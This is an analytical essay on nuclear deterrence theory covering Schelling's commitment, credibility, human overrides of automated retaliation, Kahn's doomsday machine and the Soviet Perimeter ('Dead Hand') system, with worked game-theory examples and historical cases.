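# Human override as a weakness in automated threats, and the pressure to remove people from automated decisions

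## Threats, credibility and the ways people stay in control of machines

A human override is a person's power to stop or change an automated response after something has triggered it. A burglar alarm that gives the householder thirty seconds to type in a code has an override, but an airbag does not. Engineers usually treat an override as an obvious safeguard, since sensors fail and programs contain mistakes. In deterrence theory, however, an override can weaken a threat, because a rival who knows that somebody can call off the response may bet that somebody will. Strategists faced this problem with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and it has returned as armed forces hand more of their work to software.

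Much of the theory comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who came to nuclear strategy through his work on bargaining. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the central idea struck him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then repeatedly saw the idea at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

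### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means using threats to prevent an act. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, Schelling, for want of a better word, proposed "compellence" for using threats to bring an act about.

Deterrence and compellence differ in who has to act. A state that wants to deter lays a minefield or stations troops, then waits. The rival chooses when, if ever, to take the step that triggers the consequences. A state that wants to compel has to start something itself and keep it up until the rival gives way. It therefore needs a deadline, because otherwise the rival can put off complying forever. It also has to make clear how much compliance is enough, since a demand to go back, unlike a demand to stop, doesn't specify how far.

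Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, a study of nuclear threats that a computer would carry out, give the usual reasons: a target that complies has visibly given in, people tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to change things, and giving in may leave the target weaker in the next dispute.

Either sort of threat also needs a promise to spare a rival who complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the person expects to live by stopping. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that handing decisions to AI may make the punishment more believable. But the promise becomes harder to believe if nobody can easily reverse the decision, or if the rival suspects that nobody can.

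### An empty threat, worked out backwards

A threat's credibility is how likely a rival thinks it is to be carried out. Credibility is low when carrying out the threat would badly hurt the side that made it. Schelling wrote that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt American troops would defend France.

Suppose state A threatens state B with all-out war if B seizes a disputed island. The numbers below are invented, and only their ranking and rough size matter.

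| What happens | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| B leaves the island alone | 0 | 0 |
| B seizes it and A holds back | −10 | +10 |
| B seizes it and A goes to war | −100 | −100 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting from the end, a method they call backward induction. Once B has the island, A must choose between losing 10 and losing 100, so A holds back. B can work this out in advance, so B is choosing between 0 and +10 and takes the island. A's threat was empty because A had good reason to make it but no reason to carry it out. In this example, B's seizure is defiance, and A's decision to hold back after real defiance is restraint.

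An empty threat can be part of a stable outcome. Suppose B plans to leave an island alone, and A plans to go to war if B seizes it. Neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, because B avoids a war and A never has to fight one. This makes the pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome, even though A would not go to war if B seized the island. Roger Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* why early game theory tended to overlook this problem. John von Neumann had argued that one could reduce any game, however many moves it had, to a single simultaneous choice of plans, but this reduction hides questions of timing. Schelling's examples, which depended on timing, helped prompt the work of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in the 1960s and 1970s, and Selten formalized the idea of a credible threat.

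Real rivals are seldom as certain as B. If B thinks there is a probability *p* that A will fight, seizing the island is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is positive only when *p* is less than one in eleven. So a threat this terrible works if B sees only about a 9 per cent chance that A will carry it out. Schelling went on to develop a theory of threats that work by raising a shared risk, known as brinkmanship. But in *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observed that a threat is too large only when its size makes people disbelieve it, as a threat of atomic destruction for small misdemeanours would.

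One way to get from zero to 9 per cent is to seem a little out of control. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling accepted that such displays can impress people, but doubted that a government that has to look responsible in everything else could keep one up. He thought it would be hard to stop the Soviets from expecting Washington to reconsider and find a way to give them "one more chance". He preferred to change the situation so that A would choose differently at the end or have no last choice to make.

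### Chicken and the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, both are likely to die. The numbers in the table are again invented, and the first figure in each cell is for driver 1.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Driver 1 keeps going | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

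Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. There are two equilibria in which one yields and the other wins, and nothing in the numbers favours either. (In a third, each keeps going one time in a hundred, and they crash one time in ten thousand.)

Now driver 1 pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of driver 2. Since driver 1's car can no longer turn, driver 2 gets −1 by swerving and −100 by going straight, and so swerves. Driver 1 is better off for having given up the option to swerve. This is a commitment, a step that prevents or penalizes a later change of course. Schelling described the paradox as "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

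The trick works only if Driver 2 sees the wheel go and still has time to turn. Schelling borrowed a phrase from accident law to describe how the committed side leaves the other the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. The trick fails if both drivers use it. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each able to make a final offer that becomes binding when signed. Neither learns of the other's letter until it arrives, so both may sign offers at prices that do not match and lose a sale they both wanted.

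The classic military case is the general who burns the bridge behind his own troops so that an advancing enemy can no longer count on their running away. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin were a modern case. They could not have held off the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that would have left Washington unable to drop the matter gracefully. The Western commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer, which let Western governments decide, when the Wall went up, that their obligation did not call for force. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this. He offers no documents to support that inference, but it matches the island game, where a rival expects the threatening side to use an exit if it has one.

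### Tying hands and sinking costs

Throwing out the wheel removes a choice altogether. More often, a commitment leaves the choice available but adds a penalty for making it. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so the buyer's refusal to go higher looks like a bluff. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost $22,000, more than the house is worth, so the refusal is sincere. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and a commitment is weaker when someone can be paid to cancel it.

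In the island game, state A would need a penalty of more than 90 for backing down to make holding back worse than a war, in which it would lose 100. Reputation may supply some of that penalty. Schelling argued that American threats were connected, so that yielding in one place would make Moscow doubt the others. A state that expects further disputes may therefore fight over an island to strengthen its position in the next one. This is the best reply to the backward argument, which assumes that the two states will have no disputes after the island. It is unclear, though, whether reputation could supply a penalty of 90 when the war would be nuclear, since there may be no next dispute.

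The political scientist James Fearon gave the device its usual name, tying hands, in his 1997 paper *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, which contrasts it with sinking costs. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they back down, typically by making a threat in public so that voters will punish a retreat. Sinking costs means spending money in advance, for instance on mobilising troops, which can't be recovered whether or not the leader carries out the threat.

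Sunk costs reveal resolve that a state already has, while tied hands can create it. Suppose A spends 20 on a mobilisation that does nothing to help it win. If B then seizes the island, A gets −30 by yielding and −120 by fighting. The gap is still 90, so A still holds back. The spending can deter B only by giving it new information. Perhaps A is a state for which losing the island would be a loss of 150, and which would therefore rather fight. A state that stood to lose only 10 would never spend 20 to prevent it, so B concludes from the spending that A is willing to fight. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though doing so raises the risk of war, because a leader with tied hands has more reason to fight if the rival does not yield.

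Schwartz and Horowitz classify automated launch systems as a form of tying hands, which means making it harder to back down from a threat later. A program doesn't take the damage of a nuclear war into account unless its designers write that in, so switching it on comes close to giving up the choice to back down. Building such a system is also expensive, but that money is spent whether or not the state carries out its threat. If people can easily switch the system off, the state can still back down, however much it spent.

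### Starting and stopping

How much control people have given up depends on what they can still do. They are usually described as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, and two other terms name the powers involved.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authorisation | Nothing happens until a person approves it | A company payment that waits for a manager's signature | An American nuclear launch, which waits for the president's order |
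| In the loop | A person must approve each action | Bank software holds a card payment until the customer confirms it | A drone's computer tracks a vehicle and the crew decides whether to fire |
| Human override | A person can stop or change an automated response after it has been triggered | The code that silences a burglar alarm before it alerts the police | The hold-fire button on a ship's automatic gun |
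| On the loop | A person can watch and intervene | A driver using cruise control, with a foot near the brake | The crew of an air-defence battery that fires by itself in automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | Nobody can intervene in time | An airbag | A naval mine |

A weapon that needs authorisation fires only if a person acts, while an automatic weapon with an override fires unless a person stops it. If the drone crew is asleep, dead or cut off, the drone launches no missile. If the sailor at the hold-fire button is in the same state, the gun fires. This matters for a threat in two ways. A leader who shrinks from retaliating can stay silent if retaliation needs authorisation, but must act quickly to stop an automatic system. A rival can also gain a great deal from decapitation, a first strike that kills the leaders or cuts their communications so that no order to retaliate goes out, if retaliation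 needs that order. The same strike gains the rival nothing if retaliation is automatic.

A government can keep the power to start a military action while giving up the power to stop it. The crew of a land-based ballistic missile, for example, can launch it but cannot call it back. Schelling found older arrangements, based on written instructions to people, that gave up both powers. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop, issued in the government's name, as false. Swiss soldiers in 1940 carried a similar instruction. Schelling thought the purpose was mainly discipline and morale, though he saw that such rules might also deter an invader who knew of them. Automated systems still depend on people too. Somebody has to design an automated launch system and switch it on, as Schwartz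 and Horowitz note, and somebody has to refrain from using any override the program allows.

Which row of the table a system belongs in depends on how much time a person has to intervene. If a ship's gun fires two seconds after detecting a missile and the sailor needs four to judge what is on the screen, the sailor is out of the loop, even with an override button. With a minute's warning, the same gun has a person on the loop. An official who promises "human control" could mean any row but the last, and may not have checked whether a person would have time to act. Lonergan writes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what the phrase means for weapons that use AI.

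## The argument that a human override weakens a threat

Suppose state A, from the island game, builds a machine that will start the war by itself ten minutes after state B seizes the island, unless an officer turns a key. Once B seizes the island, A loses 10 if the officer turns the key and 100 if the officer does not, so the officer turns it. B can foresee this as easily as it foresaw A's restraint when there was no machine. The machine does not solve A's original problem, because A still has the last choice.

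Written out in general terms, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Carrying out the threat would cost the threatening side more than yielding.
2. After defiance has triggered the response, a person can still stop it.
3. That person will see that stopping is cheaper, and will stop it.
4. The rival knows all this, and so expects to escape punishment.
5. Automation therefore commits the threatening side only if it removes the override.

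An officer with an override key may well weigh the damage of a war, which the program does not do, so the key brings back the doubt about whether the threat would be carried out that the computer was supposed to remove.

### How sure the rival has to be

The argument treats the rival as certain of what the officer will do. Let *v* be the chance, in the rival's estimate, that a person will stop the response. The rival gains *G* if its defiance goes unpunished and loses *L* if the punishment arrives. On average, defiance brings the rival

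*vG* − (1 − *v*)*L*,

which is more than zero only if *v* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If the prize is worth 10 and the punishment would mean a loss of 90, a rival expects to gain by defying the threat only if *v*, the chance of a cancellation, exceeds 0.9. If the prize is worth 40 and the punishment would mean a loss of 60, *v* need only exceed 0.6. A rival that puts *v* at 0.8 expects to lose 10 by defying the first threat and to gain 20 by defying the second. So an override weakens a threat but does not always stop it from deterring.

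*L* here is a net loss, after counting anything the rival keeps. In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (2000), the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that deterrence succeeds if the harm from the punishment, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the gain. This condition fits punishments that let the rival keep what it took. With a prize of 40 and a punishment of 60, the rival can expect to gain from defiance once *v* passes one third. An override therefore weakens a threat most when the punishment is moderate and the rival stands to take something valuable.

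A government might try to compensate by threatening something worse. Increasing *L* from 90 to 990, against a prize of 10, raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99. But a worse punishment usually does more harm to the threatening side too, which gives the person with the override a stronger reason to use it. If the rival's estimate of *v* therefore rises from 0.85 to 0.995, the bigger threat fails where the smaller one would have worked.

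### Where the premises can fail

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats to do what a person would want to do anyway, such as fighting back when attacked, from threats of acts the person would have no incentive to perform. A human override does not weaken the first kind, because the officer would want the response to go ahead. The argument therefore concerns the second kind, such as a promise to fight a nuclear war for an ally. Retaliation after a nuclear attack may also belong to the second kind, even though it sounds natural. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) points out that in purely economic terms there is no reason to retaliate, because retaliation cannot prevent a catastrophe that has already happened.

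A state that yields can also lose more than the thing in dispute, because yielding weakens its threats elsewhere. A government would like every place it protects to be as plainly worth fighting for as California, but it cannot make them so at will. Schelling doubted that the United States could identify itself with Pakistan as it did with Britain, however many treaties it signed.

A rival cannot easily verify that no person can stop the response. In Chicken, the other driver sees the steering wheel thrown from the car, but nobody can see that a program has no cancel command. A state could announce that it had removed the override while secretly keeping one. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a rival may doubt whether an automated system exists or is switched on, especially when the stakes look too low to justify the risk. They suggest that a state could test the system in view of others, announce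 it publicly or send private messages. They also argue that partial belief is enough, and by the threshold this is true in some cases. Suppose B is sure that A would use any override it had, but sees a 15 per cent chance that A has none. Then *v* is 0.85, which is low enough for a punishment of 90 to protect a prize of 10, but too high for a punishment of 60 to protect a prize of 40.

A person's control over a threat need not weaken it if others believe the person would carry it out. Schelling retells an episode from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a maker of explosives walks past the London police with nitroglycerine in his jacket and his hand on the device that would set it off. He has complete control over the device and every reason not to use it, but the police leave him alone because they believe he would. The man attributes this to his character.

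In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders of ordinary character can have a similar effect. Under extreme stress they may act from anger, panic or a wish for revenge, and each side knows this about the other. A nuclear threat can then be credible even though a person keeps the choice, because nobody can be sure that the person will choose sensibly. Pauly and McDermott cite Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor, which its leaders knew was a huge gamble. In 1941 General Tojo told the prime minister, Prince Konoe, that a man sometimes has to shut his eyes and jump.

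This is the strongest objection to the argument, because even a small chance of rage is enough to deter a rival when *v* has to exceed 0.9. But emotion does not always make retaliation more likely. Johnson notes that frightened people tend to avoid risks, while angry people tend to accept them. A rival should therefore raise its estimate of *v* if it expects the leader to react with fear, and it has less to worry about if the leader is known to be calm. A government also has much less control over its leader's temperament than over whether an override exists.

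Panic can also strengthen an automated threat, because a leader who freezes does not cancel the response. Automation with an override can therefore make punishment more likely than human authorisation would, even if punishment is still far from certain. To that extent, the claim that automation commits a leader to a threat only when the override is removed is too strong.

The person at the override need not share the state's interests. Schelling suggested turning a threat over to an agent whose salary or business reputation depends on carrying it out, and who bears none of the further consequences. In the 1960s some people proposed giving nuclear weapons directly to German troops, arguing that Germans would be less reluctant than Americans to use them and that Soviet leaders knew this. An override weakens a threat less when someone like this holds it. But an officer chosen for being reluctant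 to use the override is also a poor safeguard against a false trigger.

The rival may know much less than the argument assumes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, President George Bush privately decided that the United States would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical or biological ones. But his letter to Saddam Hussein warned of "a terrible price", and his secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately left the Iraqi foreign minister with the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible. Iraq used neither chemical nor biological weapons. The head of Iraqi military intelligence later claimed that Saddam had been convinced the Americans would reply with nuclear weapons. No automated system was involved, but if the claim is true, the threat worked even though the person in control had already decided not to carry it out.

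Sagan gives good reasons for doubting Iraqi officials' claim that nuclear threats restrained them. The officials could win sympathy abroad by presenting their country as a victim of such threats, and blaming the bomb looked better to their own commanders than admitting that the leaders feared for themselves. Bush's letter had also warned against terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, and Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields anyway. Whatever Saddam believed, a bluff can work only while the other side doesn't know it is one, and the American leaders later revealed theirs in their memoirs. That makes it harder for a later president to rely on the same hints.

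Ignorance can also make a threat fail. In 1950 China tried to warn the United States that it would fight if American forces occupied all of North Korea. China fully intended to do so, but according to Schelling, the Americans missed the message, misunderstood it or did not believe it, and they kept advancing.

### Putting a price on the override

So far the officer has been able to use the override without penalty. Suppose instead that using it carries a penalty, *K*. The threatening side then loses *C* if the response runs and *B* + *K* if the officer stops it, where *B* is the loss from yielding. The officer stops the response if *C* is greater than *B* + *K*.

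With *C* = 100 and *B* = 20, the officer stops the response only if *K* is below 80. (At exactly 80, the two choices are equally bad.) So a state can commit itself by raising *K* as well as by deleting the override. Deletion is the extreme case, in which the officer cannot stop the response whatever penalty they accept. An advantage of raising *K* is that the officer can still stop a response to a false trigger without penalty, if the penalty applies only to backing down after real defiance.

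A penalty smaller than 80 may also help, because a rival seldom knows the other side's costs exactly. Suppose B thinks that *C* could be anything from 50 to 150, with all values equally likely, and knows that yielding would cost A 20. With no penalty, A would always stop the response. As the penalty, *K*, rises, B must allow for more cases where A would let it run.

| Penalty for using the override (*K*) | Chance that A stops the response (*v*) | Prize 10, punishment 90 | Prize 40, punishment 60 |
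|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | B defies | B defies |
| 50 | 0.8 | B holds back | B defies |
| 80 | 0.5 | B holds back | B holds back |

In this example, a penalty just above 40 is enough to protect the smaller prize, and the larger one needs a penalty just above 70.

Governments mostly raise *K* by staking their reputation in public. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa, now Taiwan. Schelling thought the resolution itself created an obligation, and summed up its message as "Behold us in the public ritual of getting ourselves genuinely committed". He added that such resolutions would carry less weight if Congress passed one for every small territory. Trade union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks. The leaders may then lose their positions if they settle for less than the members expect, and the employer faces a strike that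 the leaders can no longer call off.

A financial penalty, such as the house buyer's bet, is weaker because the other side can pay to have it cancelled. Schelling noted that making the same bet with many people would help, because negotiating with them all would be expensive. A rival could not pay to reverse a loss of reputation, because no single person could restore it.

Reputation has a different flaw, because people can find excuses for backing down. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment, since the threat can no longer prevent anything and only the commitment gives a reason to carry it out. After seizing the island, B would be wise to help A find a reading of its promise that A has not broken. *K* is therefore liable to shrink just when A needs it.

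Moscow's conduct over Cuba in 1962 shows how a government can look for a way to interpret its own threat so that it need not act. In September the Soviet government declared that an attack on Cuba would be the beginning of the unleashing of war. When the United States Navy surrounded the island in October, the Soviet government accused Washington of piracy. Schelling thought Moscow had chosen its words to dismantle a commitment that was never quite complete. He also thought a government cannot easily do this with words alone, because other governments notice.

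A government that cancels an automated response has an unusually convenient excuse. It can say that the sensors were faulty and take credit for preventing an accident. If the rival expects the government to say this and others to accept it, the rival will expect a smaller penalty for cancelling than the original announcement suggested.

### The commitment trap

How large is *K* in practice? The best-known argument that it can be very large comes from Sagan, who was writing about the American policy of "calculated ambiguity". Officials refused to say whether the United States would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Sagan lists five things that affect whether a rival believes such a threat:

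- the interests at stake
- the military cost of the enemy's reply
- the leader's general reputation
- the legitimacy of the act
- the reputation that the leader would lose by not following through

In the notation above, *B* includes the interests at stake, *C* includes the enemy's reply and the outcry over an illegitimate act, and *K* is the reputation lost by not following through. Sagan argues that rivals can judge the first three factors in advance and should discount what a leader says about them in a crisis. Only *K* should change much when the leader makes a threat. The threat works by raising *K*, so a president who would otherwise have preferred a conventional reply may feel bound to use nuclear weapons. Sagan calls this the commitment trap.

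Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no direct test. Sagan's main evidence is again the Cuban crisis. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When American intelligence found the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. General Maxwell Taylor told him that American credibility everywhere depended on a response, and Kennedy agreed.

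Kennedy clearly felt the penalty, even though his warnings had been vague. It is less clear whether it determined what he did. His staff had drafted a speech announcing an air attack on the missiles, but he chose a naval blockade. His earlier words seem to have ruled out inaction while leaving him several ways to act.

Susan Martin, one of Sagan's critics, made much the same point in general terms. She argued that a state damages its reputation by failing to carry out a punishment, but not by carrying it out with other weapons. A survey experiment in the United States gives her some support. Respondents did not mark down a president who hinted at nuclear retaliation and then retaliated with conventional weapons, though they did mark down one who did so after an explicit nuclear threat. But leaders may fear a penalty that voters would not impose. The decision depends on the *K* that the leader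 believes in, and Sagan reports that scholars who disagree about the value of reputation agree that leaders worry about it.

Backing down from an explicit threat probably brings a larger penalty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putin's Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap* considers calls for Washington to match Putin's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. It argues that if Russia then used a nuclear weapon, President Biden would essentially have to reply in kind or lose the ability to make any effective threat again. That may overstate the case, for the reason Martin gives. Still, a public automated threat would specify both the trigger and the response, leaving less room to substitute a milder punishment. Its owner could blame a malfunction but would have few other ways to hide a retreat.

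A large *K* has a drawback even for the side that wants it. In *Correspondence* about the article, Sagan wrote that the threat should make an attack less likely, but it also makes nuclear retaliation more likely if the attack comes. With the earlier values of *C* = 100 and *B* = 20, an uncommitted state loses 20 when its rival defies it, while a fully committed state loses 100. By this rough test, commitment is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of defiance to less than a fifth of what it would have been.

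That may be hard to achieve, because a rival can defy a threat that it believes. Sagan describes several ways this could happen:

- The threat may come too late, as Kennedy's did, after the rival has already decided to act.
- The rival may keep its attack just small enough, in its own estimate, to avoid the response.
- The rival may hope that nobody will trace the attack to it.

A false warning or an unauthorised attack could also trigger the response, and making the threat more credible does not remove that danger. Sagan concluded that Washington should instead promise devastating conventional retaliation, which a president would have less reason to cancel.

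### Unwilling, unable or under pressure

A rival who hopes that a person will prevent retaliation may be counting on that person to be unwilling or unable to retaliate, or to give in to persuasion or coercion. Automation affects each of these weaknesses differently.

| What the rival counts on | Retaliation needs a person's order | Automatic, with an override | Automatic, without an override |
|---|---|---|---|
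| The leader does not want to retaliate | No retaliation | The leader cancels it | Retaliation |
| The leader is dead or cut off | No retaliation | Retaliation | Retaliation |
| The rival persuades or coerces the leader | No retaliation | The leader cancels it | Retaliation |

The argument that an override weakens a threat is mainly about a leader who does not want to retaliate. Removing the override addresses that problem, and so does a sufficiently high *K*.

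An override does not weaken a threat meant to deter a decapitating strike, because dead leaders cannot use it. A government that fears only such a strike can therefore automate its retaliation and keep the power to cancel it. Schwartz and Horowitz treat decapitation as a separate motive for automation, which they expect to matter to countries whose nuclear forces might not survive a first strike. A government that fears decapitation may instead give subordinates authority to act. Sagan cites evidence that Saddam did so in the Gulf War, when a special military unit had orders to use chemical and biological weapons if Baghdad suffered a nuclear attack. Sagan worries that fear of decapitation makes such delegation more common, which raises the chance that an officer will act on a mistaken report.

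A rival can use persuasion or coercion to change the mind of a leader who was willing to retaliate when the crisis began. It can threaten a further strike if the leader retaliates, which raises *C*. It can offer to hand back half the island, which lowers *B*, or supply a face-saving story, which lowers *K*. It can also threaten the officer who holds the key, whose personal losses may have little to do with the state's. The Norwegian and Swiss orders to treat any instruction to stop as false defended against some of this, because they left an invader little to gain by extracting a surrender order.

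Businesses have the same problem with robbers, and some solve it by taking control away from their staff. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks, and time locks on bank vaults. A robber gains nothing by threatening a clerk who cannot open the vault. The bank can still open it when the lock releases in the morning, but the staff cannot open it when a robber is likely to be there.

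A government could likewise put its override in a distant place, or divide it between two officers who must both agree to stop the response. Either step would make coercion harder. Dividing the override would do less about reluctance, because if war would mean a loss of 100 and yielding a loss of 20, both officers may want to stop the response.

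## Doomsday machines and the Soviet Perimeter system

A designer could also build a machine that needs no key, rather than divide the key between two officers. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, described an extreme version of this idea in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In a chapter that Air Force Magazine later excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a $10 billion device whose only function is to destroy all human life. The device would lie deep underground, out of an enemy's reach, and a computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off.

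### Kahn's tests for a deterrent

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable, according to a summary from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped to found. The Doomsday Machine fails on control but does well on the first four. Nothing could be more frightening, no official can lose their nerve, and even a sceptical enemy can follow how it works. Kahn set accidents aside with the words "barring such things as coding errors", though he called such errors an important technical consideration.

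"Inexorable" and "controllable" are hard to combine, because an enemy can hope that whoever controls the response will stop it.

Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because, if deterrence failed, it would kill "too many people" and kill them "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. But he did not think an override would make it acceptable. He wrote that even if decision-makers could control the device reliably, neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He thought most leaders would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or give way to the point of surrender, than build it. Kahn had once been wary of discussing the idea in case some colonel drew up a formal requirement for one, and he was surprised that everyone found it unacceptable. Since the punishment was the end of humanity, their reaction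 is weak evidence of how people would judge a smaller automatic response.

Kahn also described a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", meant to deter offences less serious than an attack on the United States. A rival has most reason to doubt that a human leader would carry out a threat over such offences. Washington would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a computer with extensive information about world affairs would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine, so the two codes could not both be obeyed. The two countries would be like drivers in a game of Chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels.

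### Dr. Strangelove and the secret machine

Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND colleague of Kahn's, writes in a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Stanley Kubrick took the name and the concept from Kahn. In Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built such a machine. A rogue American commander sends bombers without the president's permission, and a single explosion sets off the machine.

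In a line quoted in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Dr. Strangelove, the president's science adviser, praises the machine's "automated and irrevocable decision-making process which rules out human meddling" and calls the machine completely credible. The film has a madman state the conclusion of the argument against overrides. But the Soviet premier, who loves surprises, had been waiting to announce the machine the following Monday. Strangelove protests to the Soviet ambassador that the whole point of it "is lost, if you keep it a secret".

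A secret doomsday machine exposes its owner to the full risk of an accident without deterring anyone. A government that built an automatic system and hid it would therefore need some other reason for having one. The Soviet Union kept its system, Perimeter, secret.

### How Perimeter works

The designers of the Soviet Perimeter system, widely known as the Dead Hand, were worried about a decapitating strike on the country's leadership. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that from the late 1960s Soviet planners meant to ride out an attack and then retaliate, so a launch order had to reach the missiles after bombs had begun to fall.

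Soviet officials had some reason to think the Americans might try a decapitating strike. Press accounts of Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 statement of American nuclear strategy, suggested that Soviet leaders would be early targets. The United States then put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Central Committee's defence department, said the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles and so could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow. He was interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon.

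The accounts that leave people in charge describe five steps:

1. **Activation.** In peacetime the equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order. If leaders suspect an attack, they hold a conference call and send a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for an order. Podvig thinks the call would have to include the president (in Soviet times the general secretary), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Since the command does not launch anything, they can send it while still unsure whether an attack is under way. It also empowers a reserve command post to act if the next two conditions are met.
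2. **Sensors.** Instruments look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as radiation, ground shock and changes in air pressure.
3. **The check for a link.** The reserve post has to establish that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. If the leaders are still in contact, the decision remains theirs, and they may decide not to retaliate. Podvig thinks they might have let a single missile, or even a single explosion, go unanswered as a probable accident.
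4. **The transfer of authority.** If the link is dead, the decision passes to people in the reserve post. The journalist David Hoffman, whom The War Zone quotes in *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, describes three duty officers in a deep underground bunker shaped like a globe, who would have to decide whether to launch.
5. **The command rockets.** The officers launch a few rockets that carry radio transmitters. As these cross the country, they broadcast launch orders straight to the surviving missiles, bypassing every headquarters in between.

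The last step is the best documented, because American intelligence watched a test of it. On 13 November 1984 it tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and later scholar of nuclear command, explained the launches in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. A radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missile fields in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a missile there, which launched automatically towards Kamchatka in the Soviet far east. The test showed that a rocket could relay a launch order, but because the test was planned, it could not show who or what would give the order in a war.

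Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to a 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked to perfect it. The Russian defence ministry's website gives the year as 1986, as Leonid Ryabikhin reports in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019).

### Who makes the last decision

People who knew the system disagree about the fourth step. Several of them gave interviews for the Pentagon study between 1989 and 1993, and William Burr and Svetlana Savranskaya summarise the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

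| Source | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces | It exists, nobody needs to push a button, and it is switched on only in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Deputy director of a missile research institute | He and his staff designed it, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
| Andrian Danilevich | Retired colonel-general | The Soviets explored it, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped |
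| Bruce Blair, 1993 | American researcher | It exists, and a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" |
| Pavel Podvig, 2025 | Researcher on Russian nuclear forces | Officials discussed it, but the system never operated that way |

Surikov added that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin, who later told the Americans that it existed. Surikov and Korobushin could both have been honest if Korobushin was loosely describing a manual system, but that is a guess. Korobushin also had an interest in making retaliation sound certain, since he was a Russian general speaking to a Pentagon contractor.

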